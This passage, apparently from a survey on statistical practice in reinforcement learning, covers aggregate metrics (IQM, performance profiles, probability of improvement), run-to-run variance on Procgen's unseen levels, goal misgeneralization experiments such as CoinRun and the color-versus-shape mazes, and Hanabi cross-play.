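IQM = (0.3 + 0.4 + 0.6 + 0.8) / 4 = 0.525

The ordinary mean is 1.05. If the best run had scored 1.2 instead of 5.0, the mean would have fallen to 0.575, but the IQM would not have changed.

The IQM also gives narrower confidence intervals than the median. To test how many runs each statistic requires, Agarwal and colleagues compared two sets of SPR runs after artificially raising the scores in one set. With the median, they needed about 25 runs per game to detect a 25% improvement and 100 to detect a 10% improvement. They needed far fewer with the IQM, which was also less biased. SPR's expected IQM differed by 0.006 between experiments with three runs and with 100, compared with 0.05 for the median.

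But the IQM can hide failures. If 25 of 100 runs on a single task score 0 and 75 score 800, the IQM is 800 because it excludes all the failures along with 25 of the successes. The mean is 600. If a new version of the algorithm eliminated the failures, the mean would rise to 800 and the IQM would not change.

Patterson and colleagues saw rare but catastrophic DQN failures in nearly every environment they tested. In Lunar Lander, some agents flew away and collected huge penalties. In Cliff World, some got stuck in a corner, and a few learned to jump off the cliff immediately. Dropping these runs as outliers hides a weakness of the algorithm.

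Patterson and colleagues consider the IQM most useful across collections of environments, as they say its designers intended. It helps there because some Atari games are almost trivial and others nearly impossible, and both can distort an average. But the IQM can hide failures even across many tasks. If a fifth of the runs on every game fail, most or all of those failures may fall in the lowest quarter of scores, which the IQM drops.

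The optimality gap, which Agarwal and colleagues also suggest reporting, does count them. It measures how far scores fall short of a target on average, ignoring anything above the target. In the single-task example, if scores are normalized so that a target of 800 equals 1, the gap is 0.25.

### Performance profiles

A performance profile shows all the scores at once. For each score τ, it gives the share of runs that did better:

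F(τ) = (number of runs with a score above τ) / (*M* × *N*)

Here *M* is the number of tasks and *N* is the number of runs on each. For the eight scores in the IQM example, the profile is 50% at τ = 0.5, 25% at τ = 0.9 and 12.5% at τ = 2. A single run, however extreme, can change the profile's height by at most 1/(*M* × *N*), which is 12.5 percentage points in this example.

If 25 of 100 runs score 0, the curve for that task starts at 75% and stays there until it reaches the successful runs' score, so the failures that the IQM leaves out are easy to see.

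If one algorithm's curve is above another's at every score, that algorithm is the better choice whatever score a user needs, but the curves usually cross. On Atari at 200 million frames, IQN, which learns a distribution of returns, seemed to do better than Rainbow at scores above twice the human level and worse at lower scores, a difference that a single average would hide.

The stratified bootstrap can add a confidence band to the curve, which Agarwal and colleagues illustrate with ten runs per game. Tanaka and Mahmood object that profiles work less well for studying tasks one at a time. Their survey would have needed more than 100 separate curves, so they prefer a single number, IPR-90, for each task.

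### Probability of improvement

Agarwal and colleagues also suggest reporting how likely it is that a run of algorithm X will beat a run of algorithm Y on a randomly chosen task:

P(X > Y) = (1/*M*) × [P(X₁ > Y₁) + … + P(X_M > Y_M)]

To estimate the probability that X outscores Y on one task, researchers can compare every run of X with every run of Y and count a tie as half a win. If X scores 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9 and Y scores 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, X wins six of the nine comparisons, so the estimate is 67%.

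Agarwal and colleagues applied this measure to published claims on Procgen, using ten runs per game. UCB-DrAC had only a 40–50% chance of beating PLR, a method it was claimed to improve on. For several other claimed improvements, the chance was 50–70%.

An improvement can be real even if the probability is near 50%. If both algorithms' scores follow bell curves with the same standard deviation, the probability depends only on *d*/*s*. A difference of one standard deviation gives 76%. A true gain of 2 points when *s* is 5, which takes 99 runs to detect reliably, gives only 61%. The measure also ignores the size of the gain, so an algorithm that always wins by 1% gets the same probability as one that always wins by 100%.

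### The risk of one run

In the same example, one run of the better algorithm would do worse than one run of the other 39% of the time, even if thousands of runs had established the 2-point gain. This risk matters to someone who will train only one agent.

Patterson and colleagues recommend tolerance intervals for readers who care about how each agent performs. A common choice is an interval meant to contain the performance of 90% of all possible runs, with 95% confidence.

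When there are few runs, even the range from the worst to the best may not be wide enough. The probability that it contains at least 90% of all possible runs is

1 − *n* × 0.9^(*n*−1) + (*n* − 1) × 0.9^*n*

The chance that the lowest and highest scores span at least 90% of the distribution is 8% with five independent runs and 26% with ten, and it reaches 95% only at 46. With fewer than 46 runs, an interval that covers 90% of the distribution with 95% confidence has to extend beyond the observed scores or assume a shape for the distribution. Tanaka and Mahmood ran each task 100 times, which was enough to avoid this. Ten runs are too few to establish where 90% of scores fall, but a researcher can still plot all of them.

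### Tuning and testing on separate runs

None of these intervals corrects for choosing hyperparameters on the same runs that produce the final score. Choosing them this way raised DER's score even when all eight settings were identical. Patterson and colleagues recommend comparing settings first, then training the chosen one again with new seeds and reporting only the new runs.

Testing the chosen hyperparameter setting with new runs gives an unbiased estimate of its score, but another setting may be better. If a researcher compares settings using ten runs each and then tests the chosen one with 100, the final confidence interval will be narrow but won't reflect the uncertainty in the choice.

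Patterson and colleagues propose resampling the tuning runs, picking the best setting each time, and reporting the spread of the winning averages. This captures the uncertainty in tuning, but as they describe it, the same resampled runs both pick the winner and provide its score, so the score is still biased upward. With eight equally good settings and ten runs each, it would be about 0.6 standard deviations too high, compared with 0.45 for reporting the best average without resampling. The final score still requires runs with new seeds.

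Both algorithms also need the same tuning effort. Patterson and colleagues give an example in which a new method seemed much better than DQN on Lunar Lander, but DQN was using settings chosen for another task. Retuning DQN greatly improved its performance. They advise researchers to try the same number of settings for each algorithm and not to tune the seed.

### Paying for the runs

Many research groups don't have the compute for 99 runs on every game, but a claim about a whole benchmark needs fewer runs per task than a claim about one task. If *s* is 5 points on each of 26 games, detecting an average gain of 2 points takes about 98/26, or four runs per game. With so few runs, the bootstrap interval would still be slightly too narrow, and the experiment would show little about any particular game.

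Pairing runs can also reduce the number needed. Patterson and colleagues suggest giving the environment its own seed, so that two algorithms face the same starting positions and random events, and then analyzing the difference within each pair. They show that this gives a clearer comparison of DQN with another algorithm on Mountain Car. If paired scores have a correlation of ρ, pairing multiplies the required number of runs by 1 − ρ.

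Using the same seeds for both algorithms may not reduce the number of runs needed by much in larger experiments. Agarwal and colleagues trained DER twice on Atari 100k with the same 100 seeds and found little correlation between the two sets of scores, because graphics processors introduced further variation. Scores from two different algorithms are therefore unlikely to correlate much when they share seeds.

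Another option is to add runs in stages and stop once the result is clear, but checking an ordinary test five times at the 5% level raises the false positive rate to about 14%. Mathieu and colleagues designed AdaStop, an adaptive test for comparing agents, to account for repeated checks.

Patterson and colleagues also recommend asking a narrower question. A paper about a new way of sampling past experience can compare DQN with and without the new method, and doesn't need to rank ten unrelated algorithms. A group that can complete only five runs can still publish them if it describes the result as preliminary.

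### What a report should contain

- The number of independent runs per algorithm and task, the reason for that number, and what the seeds controlled.
- The score of every run, including failures, so that others can reanalyze the results or combine them with new runs.
- How the experimenters measured performance, including when they tested the agents, on how many episodes, and the time limit per episode. Patterson and colleagues found that a short limit on Mountain Car hid the worst results, which raised the average and made runs look more consistent.
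- The difference between the algorithms, with a 95% confidence interval and the method used to calculate it. A bar of one standard error each way is only about a 58% interval with three runs.
- A separate measure of the spread between runs, such as a tolerance interval or IPR-90, and the share of runs that failed.
- For a benchmark with many tasks, the IQM with a stratified bootstrap interval, a performance profile, and results for each task.
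- The settings tried for each algorithm, including the baselines, and confirmation that the final scores come from new seeds.
- The number of comparisons made, including any that the paper leaves out of its main results.

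## Differences between runs on unseen levels

Most of the comparisons so far scored agents on their training tasks. Benchmarks such as Procgen also test agents on new levels, where runs with the same training score can perform differently.

The generalization gap measures how much worse an agent does on new levels. Zhang, Ballas and Pineau (2018), in *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, define it as

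gap = (*R*₁ + … + *R_N*)/*N* − (*U*₁ + … + *U_M*)/*M*

where the *R*s are the agent's returns on *N* training levels and the *U*s its returns on *M* unseen ones. An agent that solves 99% of its training levels and 67% of new ones has a gap of 32 points. A small gap isn't always good news, since an agent that solves 10% of both has a gap of zero. In the Procgen paper, Cobbe and colleagues found that some games had small gaps only because the agents did badly everywhere.

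### CoinRun and the number of training levels

The CoinRun paper is the standard reference for the size of the gap. Cobbe and colleagues used PPO to train some agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels and others on an unlimited supply. Each agent trained for 256 million steps and then played 10,000 test episodes. They repeated the experiment five times, with a basic three-layer network and with a deeper one called IMPALA. The table shows the average percentage of levels solved.

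| Training levels | Basic network: training | Unseen | Gap | IMPALA: training | Unseen | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 32.7 | 99.4 | 66.6 | 32.8 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 27.3 | 99.2 | 80.3 | 18.9 |
| 1,000 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 23.2 | 97.7 | 84.8 | 12.9 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 11.8 | 97.7 | 95.9 | 1.8 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 1.7 | 98.0 | 97.8 | 0.3 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 0.8 | 98.1 | 98.3 | −0.2 |

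Cobbe and colleagues report that agents with the basic network overfit substantially when trained on fewer than 4,000 levels and noticeably even at 16,000. The IMPALA agents had almost closed the gap between training and test performance at 4,000 levels, so the number of levels an agent needs to generalize depends on its network.

The generalization gap also depends on the game. In a maze game, IMPALA agents with added memory still had a gap of 12 points after training on 16,000 mazes. Across the 16 Procgen games, agents needed up to 10,000 levels to close the gap. The standard training sets have only 200 or 500 levels, so most agents overfit. The sets are deliberately small so that there is a gap to measure.

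### Equal training scores in mazes

*A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues, 2018) compared agents that had all reached the highest possible training reward. The agents moved through small mazes, collecting two good objects, avoiding two bad ones and then picking up a key to finish. A perfect episode earned 2.1 points.

In the simplest version, an open room, agents with convolutional networks (the usual kind for images) averaged 2.1 on their training levels whether they had 10 levels or 10,000. On unseen levels, they averaged −0.1 with 10 training levels, 1.2 with 100, 2.0 with 1,000 and 2.1 with 10,000. With 1,000 training levels, agents with fully connected networks also averaged 2.1 in training but only 1.6 on unseen levels.

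Zhang and colleagues then made the rewards arbitrary. In each training level, every object had a 50% chance of being switched from good to bad or from bad to good, so an agent could do well only by memorizing which objects were good in which level. With 1,000 such levels, agents still averaged 2.0 in training, but about −0.1 on unseen levels with the normal rewards.

According to the paper's abstract, "the same agents and learning algorithms" could have drastically different test performance. The large differences followed changes in the number of levels, the difficulty of the mazes, the rewards or the network, so this is not a finding about random seeds.

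The experiment can't separate the effect of the seed from the effects of network design, learning rate and the strength of the incentive to explore. For each setting, Zhang and colleagues trained 20 agents, choosing all three at random for each agent, and then reported the three or five agents with the highest training rewards.

Zhang, Ballas and Pineau came closer to isolating run-to-run variance by averaging five runs with the same settings. In one task, a simulated arm had to throw a ball into the correct one of five boxes. Returns varied much more for unseen starting positions than for those used in training, although five runs give only a rough estimate of the spread.

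### Two draws behind a test score

A run's score on unseen levels depends on which training levels the generator happened to produce and on the random numbers used during training. If the training set has few wide chasms, for example, every agent trained on it may be bad at long jumps. Even when two agents train on the same set, one may learn a more general way of jumping than the other.

If the test itself is exact, the variance of the score is the sum of two parts:

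σ²(total) = σ²(levels) + σ²(training)

Here σ²(levels) is the variance between training sets after averaging over all possible runs on each set, and σ²(training) is the variance between runs on the same set, averaged over sets.

A crossed experiment can separate them. A researcher could draw ten sets of 200 levels, train an agent on each set with each of five seeds, and test all 50 agents on the same large collection of unseen levels. The variance among the five agents that share a set, averaged over the ten sets, estimates σ²(training). The average scores of the ten sets have a variance of

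σ²(levels) + σ²(training)/5

so subtracting a fifth of the first estimate leaves σ²(levels). This assumes that no seed is lucky on every set. The experiment can check that too, by comparing each seed's average over the ten sets. Bjorck and colleagues' paired runs, whose scores barely correlated despite identical starting weights, suggest that the assumption is reasonable.

The distinction affects what an error bar means. Suppose that the standard deviation is 3 points between training sets and 2 points between runs on one set:

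| Design | Standard error calculated from the runs | Typical error as an estimate for the whole game |
|---|---|---|
| 5 runs on one training set | 0.9 | 3.1 |
| 50 runs on one training set | 0.3 | 3.0 |
| 5 runs, each on its own training set | 1.6 | 1.6 |

Adding runs on the same set of training levels shortens the error bar but hardly improves the estimate of how the algorithm would do if trained on other levels. Giving each run its own set improves the estimate without extra training, although one run per set isn't enough to separate variation due to the levels from variation due to other randomness in training.

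If two algorithms train on the same set of levels, an easy or unrepresentative set affects both, and much of its effect cancels in the difference between their scores. The effect doesn't cancel if the set suits one algorithm better. A fixed set is therefore less of a problem for comparing two algorithms than for estimating how well one of them generalizes.

### Standard practice on Procgen

Papers that use Procgen usually train every run on the same levels. OpenAI's instructions for its training code give a command for training on the same 500 levels as the original paper. To train on a different 500, the user has to add a setting that changes the starting level number. *Hyperbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes training on only the first 200 levels as common practice. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics*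 (2026) also uses a fixed set of 200.

Error bars from runs that all use the same levels leave out σ²(levels). Using the same levels across papers makes their results easier to compare, but results across the whole field may then depend on which levels happened to be drawn.

The CoinRun results in the table are an exception because each of the five repeats had new training levels, so their spread combines both parts of the variance without separating them. The CoinRun experiments with one fixed set of 500 levels had only three to five runs per condition, too few for a useful comparison of the two spreads.

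σ²(levels) should shrink as the training sets grow, since two samples of 10,000 levels resemble each other more than two samples of ten. Moulin, Elbers and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging weights signals*, relied on a similar effect. They wanted agents whose ability to generalize varied widely, so they trained each one on a single small maze. They expected that agents trained on several mazes would have scores closer to the average. How large σ²(levels) is with Procgen's usual 200 levels remains an open question.

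### Removing the noise from testing

Real tests are finite, which adds a third source of variance. If an agent solves a share *p* of all levels, its score over *n* independent test episodes has a standard deviation of

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

With *p* = 80% and *n* = 100, this is 4 points. A group of identical agents would therefore appear to differ by about 4 points. Variances add, so the true spread is

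true spread = √(observed spread² − test noise²)

If the observed standard deviation between runs is 5 points and the test noise has a standard deviation of 4 points, the true standard deviation between runs is √(25 − 16) = 3 points. Nearly two-thirds of the observed variance is noise. Testing each agent on 1,600 episodes would reduce the noise to 1 point.

The subtraction requires a good estimate of the observed spread. If five runs have a standard deviation of 5 points, the standard deviation over many runs could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 14 points, so the true spread could be between zero and about 14 points.

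For CoinRun, the noise is small because each test had 10,000 episodes. The table gives the standard deviations for the IMPALA agents, in percentage points.

| Training levels | Spread on training levels | Spread on unseen levels | Test noise expected on unseen levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.08 | 1.91 | 0.47 |
| 500 | 0.19 | 1.07 | 0.40 |
| 1,000 | 1.04 | 2.24 | 0.36 |
| 4,000 | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.20 |
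| 16,000 | 0.17 | 0.68 | 0.15 |
| Unlimited | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.13 |

The scores of the five agents trained on 100 levels had a spread of 0.08 points on those levels, which is what test noise alone would produce, so their training scores couldn't have shown which would generalize best. On unseen levels, the agents differed by about 1.9 points after correcting for noise. With unlimited training levels, the spread on unseen levels was close to the test noise.

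A spread of 2 points is small next to a gap of 33. All five agents generalized badly, and to a similar degree. On CoinRun, the number of training levels affected test scores far more than chance did.

The formula for test noise treats every episode as if it used a new level drawn at random, but experimenters often test all their agents on the same levels. The formula then overestimates the noise and can hide real differences between agents. For example, if every agent always solves the same 80 of 100 test levels and never solves the other 20, the formula gives 4 percentage points of noise, but repeating the test on those levels would give exactly 80% each time.

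Replaying the same levels measures test noise directly. Reveron-Fonseca trained 30 agents with memory and 30 without on the red-ball task and tested them on 64 unseen maps. For agents with memory, the standard deviation between seeds was 8.7 points. By the formula, test noise would account for 28% of that variance, but the replays showed the real share was 16%. For agents without memory, the figures were 56% and 37%. With test noise removed, the standard deviations are about 8 points for agents with memory and 6 for those without.

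### Which unseen levels

Scores also depend on which levels are used for testing. Reveron-Fonseca found that some maps were much harder than others for every agent. With 64 test maps, this variation alone makes the estimated average score across all possible maps uncertain by about 7 points in either direction for agents without memory. Testing on more maps reduces this uncertainty, but training more agents doesn't.

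The choice of test levels can change the outcome of a comparison. Procgen picks these levels at random unless the experimenter sets a seed. In *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, Keshari (2026) trained agents with two kinds of network on the Procgen game Heist, then tested the same agents on three random draws of unseen levels. The p-value for the difference between the networks ranged from 0.028 to 0.27, so whether the difference was significant depended on the draw.

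### Reanalyzed claims on Procgen

Agarwal and colleagues reanalyzed published claims about six methods on the easy version of all 16 Procgen games, using ten runs per method and game. Several of the reported improvements had only a 50–70% chance of beating the older method.

Papers on Procgen often divided each method's score by PPO's and averaged the ratios, which lets a few games dominate. If a new method matches PPO on 15 games and scores four times as much on the 16th, the average ratio is 1.19, which looks like a 19% gain across all games. Agarwal and colleagues recommend scaling each game's scores by its estimated minimum and maximum instead.

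If scores follow bell curves with equal spread, a 60% probability of improvement corresponds to a true gain of 0.36 standard deviations. Detecting that gain on one game would take about 120 runs per algorithm, but if the gain were similar on all 16 games, about eight runs per algorithm on each game would be enough. Some of the claimed improvements may therefore be real but small compared with the differences between runs. The evidence that UCB-DrAC improves on PLR is weaker, because the range for that probability, 40–50%, does not exceed even odds.

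If all ten runs used the standard 200 training levels, the reanalysis measured only how reliable the rankings are for that training set. Some rankings could change with a different set of 200 levels.

### Recent scores by seed

Few papers from 2025 and 2026 publish enough test scores to show how much runs differ on unseen levels. Moulin and colleagues trained 3,000 CoinRun agents on 20 levels each and tested each on 500 unseen levels. An experiment of that size could separate the effect of the training levels from the effect of the random seed if groups of agents shared the same 20 levels. But they built the collection to teach a second network to predict from an agent's weights how well it would generalize. The agents also trained for only 150,000 steps, compared with 256 million in the original CoinRun experiments.

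Keshari gives averages and standard errors for eight Procgen games, which can be used to calculate the spread between runs. After 8 million steps, the standard deviation on unseen levels was 4% of the mean in Fruitbot and 88% in Bossfight. Each figure comes from six runs, three with each of two kinds of network, so part of the spread reflects the difference between networks. The two kinds did differ in Bossfight, and the average score there was also very low, which inflates the 88% figure.

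For Heist, Keshari trained six agents with each network for 25 million steps, enough to examine the gap between scores on training and unseen levels. An agent gets 10 points for completing a level and nothing otherwise. With the IMPALA network, the average gap was 4.47 points, with a standard deviation between runs of about 0.42. Each agent played 384 test episodes on training levels and 384 on unseen ones. By the formula, testing on that many episodes would produce a standard deviation of about 0.32 in the gap even if all the agents were identical. With the other network, the standard deviation was about 0.25, less than the formula gives for noise alone. These runs provide little evidence that different seeds led to different gaps.

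Across both networks, the agents averaged 6.94 points on training levels and 3.00 on unseen ones. Interpreting this gap requires a baseline. Random play earned 3.15 on the same unseen levels, so the agents had learned to play their training levels but did no better than chance on new ones.

The way an agent picks its actions during the test can matter more than its seed. In the game Miner, Keshari's PPO agents averaged 5.93 on unseen levels when their actions were sampled from the policy's probabilities, but only 0.60 when they always took the most likely action. Random play scored 1.17. All 11 earlier Procgen codebases that test agents on unseen levels sampled actions for agents of this kind, but nine did so without an explicit setting in the test code. Six also reported a running average of test episodes played during training, which combines the scores of several versions of the policy.

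Reveron-Fonseca's experiment has the best recent data on variation between seeds, with 30 seeds per type of agent, although all the agents trained on the same 64 maps. A second experiment, with 20 new seeds, suggests that the spread depends heavily on the training and test procedure. The agents with memory trained for 300,000 steps instead of 200,000, and Reveron-Fonseca tested each agent's best checkpoint, chosen on separate maps, instead of its last. On 64 new maps, their average success rate was 95%, compared with 84% before, and the confidence interval implies a standard deviation of about 3 points instead of 8.7. Part of the drop in standard deviation comes from having more test episodes, and part from scores that were close to the maximum.

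Average scores can also make runs look more alike than they are. In the first experiment, the true average scores of agents without memory had a standard deviation of about 6 points between seeds. On any single map, an agent's chance of success typically differed by about 14 points from the chance expected from its average score and the map's difficulty. Two agents with the same average can therefore succeed on different maps. An average also doesn't show how an agent fails, for example whether it gets lost or heads competently for the wrong object.

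## Runs that earn the same reward but pursue different goals

In goal misgeneralization, an agent in a new situation competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one only during training. An agent that heads for the wrong object can be harder to detect than one that gets lost, because it may have earned full reward throughout training. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) gave the first experimental demonstrations of this failure in deep reinforcement learning.

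### The coin and the yellow gem

Langosco and colleagues used PPO to train agents on CoinRun with the coin in its usual place at the far right, then tested them with the coin in random places. The agents still dodged enemies and obstacles, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. Placing the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

The coin still influenced the agents' behavior somewhat. An agent running to the right sometimes hits a coin by accident, so Langosco and colleagues also measured how often it would hit an invisible one. Even agents trained only with the coin at the end of the level missed the visible coin less often than the invisible one.

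A single agent can also have two mistaken goals, one in its actor and one in its critic. In an agent tested by Langosco and colleagues, the critic predicted the highest return near the wall at the end of the level, and a coin on the screen made no discernible difference to its predictions. An actor with the same goal would have stopped at the wall, but when the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent went through it and kept moving right in all 114 tests.

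One way to distinguish a wrong goal from incompetence is to compare how well two explanations fit an agent's path. The first is that a goal-directed agent produced the path, averaged over many possible goals, and the second is that an arbitrary policy did. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the agent gets low reward and the goal-directed explanation fits better. In a small grid world, an agent that walked to the goal's old position had a 99.99% probability of being goal-directed, compared with 7% for one that got stuck after its starting point changed. The calculation becomes intractable in larger environments, so experiments there need simpler measures.

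In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then replaced the line with a red line and a yellow gem. The agent went to the gem in 89% of 102 tests, not counting those where the red line blocked its way. The training reward did not favor color over shape, so it can't explain the choice. The researchers write that the behavior in each of their experiments was "consistent across multiple random seeds for training". If that were true in general, a few runs would be enough to show which goal a training setup produces.

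### One maze, 100 seeds

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, repeated the maze experiment with far more runs. They first found a flaw in the original. The program shrinks each image from 512×512 pixels to 64×64 before the agent receives it, and small objects can vanish. In a sample of 100 levels, the line was invisible about half the time and the gem about 20% of the time. An agent with no preference, which simply went to whichever object it could see, would therefore have picked the gem in about

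0.5 + (0.8 − 0.5)/2 = 65%

of tests. The original 89% is well above this, so chance visibility doesn't explain the whole result, but the preference for yellow was weaker than it looked.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek built a simpler maze, always 5×5 cells, with pure colors and no dead ends, so that neither object could block the only route to the other. Training an agent took about 40 minutes on a graphics processor instead of 40 hours, which let them train more than 1,000 agents and test them on over 10 million episodes. Agents within each group differed only in their seed. The seed controlled the initial weights and the training levels, so differences between agents combine the effects of both.

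They measured preference and capability separately. Each agent played the same 1,000 unseen levels, each containing two objects. Its preference was the share of episodes in which it reached a given object first, and its capability was the average number of steps it took to reach either one. A trained agent needed about 4 steps, while a randomly moving one needed 96. The step count distinguishes an agent that wanders aimlessly from one that goes straight to the nearer object, since both could reach each object first in half of the episodes.

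Average episode length can mislead too. If an agent takes 4 steps on 60% of levels and gets stuck on the rest until the 500-step limit, it averages 202 steps. That is worse than random, even though the agent is competent on most levels. Ramanauskas and Şimşek rarely saw this happen.

In this maze, an agent that fully prefers one object reaches it first in only about 80% of episodes, because it may step on the other object on the way. This estimate comes from a test that paired the yellow line with an invisible object. The agent stepped on the invisible object first about 20% of the time, although it could not have been aiming for it. Likewise, a score of 20% indicates a full preference for the other object. With 1,000 episodes, test noise has a standard deviation of at most 1.6 percentage points, so large differences between agents are real.

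The first 100 agents all learned, with the same code, to reach a yellow line in mazes with textured backgrounds. When given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, most strongly preferred the gem, as in the original experiment, but several had no preference and were just as capable. When the line was green instead of red, many agents preferred the line, while others still preferred the gem.

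### Color channels

Ramanauskas and Şimşek traced most of this behavior to how the agent receives images, as three grids of numbers, called channels, for red, green and blue light. Yellow is a mixture of red and green. On a black background, the objects appear in the following channels.

| Object | Red channel | Green channel | Blue channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow line or gem | visible | visible | invisible |
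| Red line | visible | invisible | invisible |
| Green line | invisible | visible | invisible |
| Blue line | invisible | invisible | visible |

During training, an agent can find the yellow line through the red channel, the green channel or both, and earns the same reward each way. An agent that learns to use only the green channel can't see a red line, so when it has to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, it goes to the gem and appears to prefer color to shape. But a green line looks to it exactly like the line from training, so if it chooses a green line over a yellow gem, it appears to prefer shape to color. An agent that uses only the red channel would show the opposite preference in each case.

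The textured backgrounds contained unequal amounts of the three colors, which may be why red and green lines gave such different results. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 new agents on black backgrounds, the red and green results became much more alike. Given a choice between a red line and a green line, the agents split roughly evenly. Many had no strong preference, as one would expect if they used both channels.

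If the explanation is right, agents that prefer the green line to the red line should also prefer the yellow gem to the red line. They tended to, with an R² of 0.56, meaning one preference accounted for 56% of the variation in the other. With 100 agents, the true R² could plausibly be from about 0.4 to 0.7. Ramanauskas and Şimşek had expected a stronger relationship, and test noise is far too small to explain the remaining variation. Both choices also involve the red line, so agents that avoided red lines for some other reason would strengthen the correlation. Blanking out one channel at a time would test the explanation more directly.

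Some agents clearly did not rely on the green channel alone. Agent-8894, named after its seed, preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem. It could not have detected the red line through the green channel, so it had probably learned something about shape as well as color.

Another 100 agents trained on a red line against a black background, where only the red channel is useful. A yellow line looks the same as a red one in that channel, so Ramanauskas and Şimşek expected no misgeneralization. But when the agents had to choose between a yellow line and a red gem, they split roughly evenly, and the researchers could not explain why. In other tests, agents from this group seemed to avoid green and blue lines, perhaps because they treated those lines as walls. The green in the yellow line may have led some agents to avoid it for the same reason.

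### Agent-439

In their largest experiment, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line on a black background. White is visible in all three channels, which gives agents more ways to solve the task. They tested each agent on 11 pairs of objects, with 1,000 levels per pair.

Of the 512 agents, only Agent-439 was both highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. An agent that used only the blue channel would make this choice, because the gem is visible in blue and the yellow line isn't. This doesn't fully explain Agent-439's preference, because at least two other agents also strongly favored blue lines but didn't prefer the gem as Agent-439 did.

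Agent-2875 did worse than random movement when both lines were pure red, green or blue, and it strongly favored purple lines. Agent-56 and Agent-3824 did not prefer the white line they had trained on over a yellow one, as if they ignored blue. Agent-2505 had no color preference and did well in every test.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek found these agents by searching 22 measurements per agent for anything unusual, and some agent will always be the most extreme on any measure. They dismiss Agent-6406 themselves. It seemed to prefer cyan to yellow, yellow to purple and purple to cyan, but all three preferences were within five percentage points of an even split. Agent-439's preference was too strong to be this kind of noise. It is less certain how rare such agents are, although a study of five or ten runs would almost certainly have missed Agent-439.

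Each training level of this very simple maze contained a single object, so the agents never had to tell a line from anything else. Ramanauskas and Şimşek acknowledge that the agents may not have learned any meaningful generalization, and they expect agents in more complex environments to show real preferences between color and shape. Pure colors are also rare outside games, and most objects in a photograph show up in all three channels, so an agent that relied on one channel would miss fewer objects than in the maze. We therefore can't infer from these results how often the seed changes an agent's goal in richer environments. The results still undermine any explanation of behavior based on a single trained agent because, as Ramanauskas and Şimşek warn, the explanation may no longer hold after retraining with another seed.

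### Predicting preferences from training history

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) asked how well an agent's training history predicts what it will pursue. They trained 12 agents in 8×8 mazes, each to reach a different object, such as a red cross. They then trained copies of each agent on a second object, chosen from eight, producing 96 more agents. Each of the 108 agents faced all 276 possible pairs of 24 objects, for 100 episodes per pair. Some of the objects had colors or shapes that no agent had trained on.

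Brown and Young first checked whether each agent's choices were coherent. They gave every object a score and assumed that

P(agent chooses A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(score of A − score of B)))

If an agent chooses A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time, the formula predicts that it will choose A over C 88% of the time. The researchers fitted the scores to three-quarters of the pairs, then used them to predict which object the agent would choose more often in each remaining pair. The predictions were right 89.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The agents had a fairly stable order of preference, even though their training had never included a choice between two objects.

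This accuracy describes consistency within one agent. Two agents with different seeds could have opposite preferences and still both reach 90%.

Shape generally influenced the agents' choices more than color. This does not contradict the color-channel result, because the network, objects and colors all differed. Preferences from the first stage of training lasted through the second, even for features that the second object lacked. When the two objects shared a feature, agents came to value it more and valued the second object's new feature less than they otherwise would have.

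To predict preferences from training history, Brown and Young describe each agent with ten numbers, one for each color and shape, and simulate how training changes them. In the simplest case, where all ten start at zero, training on object *g* gives another object *h* the value

value of *h* = value of *g* × similarity(*h*, *g*) / similarity(*g*, *g*)

The similarity between two objects is the sum of the features they share, each weighted by how readily the network learns it. In an invented example, a shared shape counts for 4 and a shared color for 1. A red cross has a similarity of 5 with itself, 4 with a blue cross and 1 with a red ring. After training on the red cross, the agent values the blue cross at 80% of the red cross and the red ring at 20%, so it would choose the blue cross over the red ring.

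The full model also allows training on one feature to change the value of another. Brown and Young fitted its 57 parameters to 298 agents, including 190 that had trained with a second, unrewarded object in some of their mazes. When they fitted the model only to agents trained in one stage, it still predicted the preferences of agents trained in two.

Brown and Young trained each agent with a single seed, so a difference between two agents with different histories could come partly from chance. They argue that the many related histories serve a similar role to repeated seeds. This is reasonable for broad patterns such as shape over color, where the effects of individual seeds partly cancel out, but it doesn't help when comparing two particular histories. The 96 two-stage agents also descend from the same 12 runs. If one of those runs picked up an odd preference by chance, all eight of its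 descendants could inherit it, and the preference would look like an effect of the first object.

The model has no information about seeds and still predicts well, which limits how much seeds can have mattered. Its remaining errors combine seed effects with its own shortcomings. Training the 12 single-object agents with five seeds each (60 runs) would begin to separate these two sources of error.

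Training history and chance may each partly determine the outcome. In the yellow-line maze, the red and green channels indicated the goal equally well, and which one an agent used seems to have depended on the seed. Brown and Young's red and blue objects each use a single channel, so chance may have played a smaller role.

### Partners from different runs

Cooperative games can also reveal differences between runs with equal scores. In the card game Hanabi, players see each other's cards but not their own. They give each other a limited number of hints about color or rank and try to play the cards in order for up to 25 points. Agents usually learn by self-play, in which copies of one policy play together, and they develop private conventions about what each hint means.

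In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) paired agents from separate training runs, a test called cross-play. Agents trained with SAD, then the leading method for Hanabi, averaged 23.97 points when paired with themselves and 2.52 when paired with agents from other runs. In one pairing, an agent hinted at a color to mean "discard your first card", but its partner took the hint to mean "play your second card".

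These agents all had the same goal, a high score, so their differences aren't a case of goal misgeneralization. But the underlying problem is the same, because the training reward does not determine which of many equally good conventions a run will adopt.

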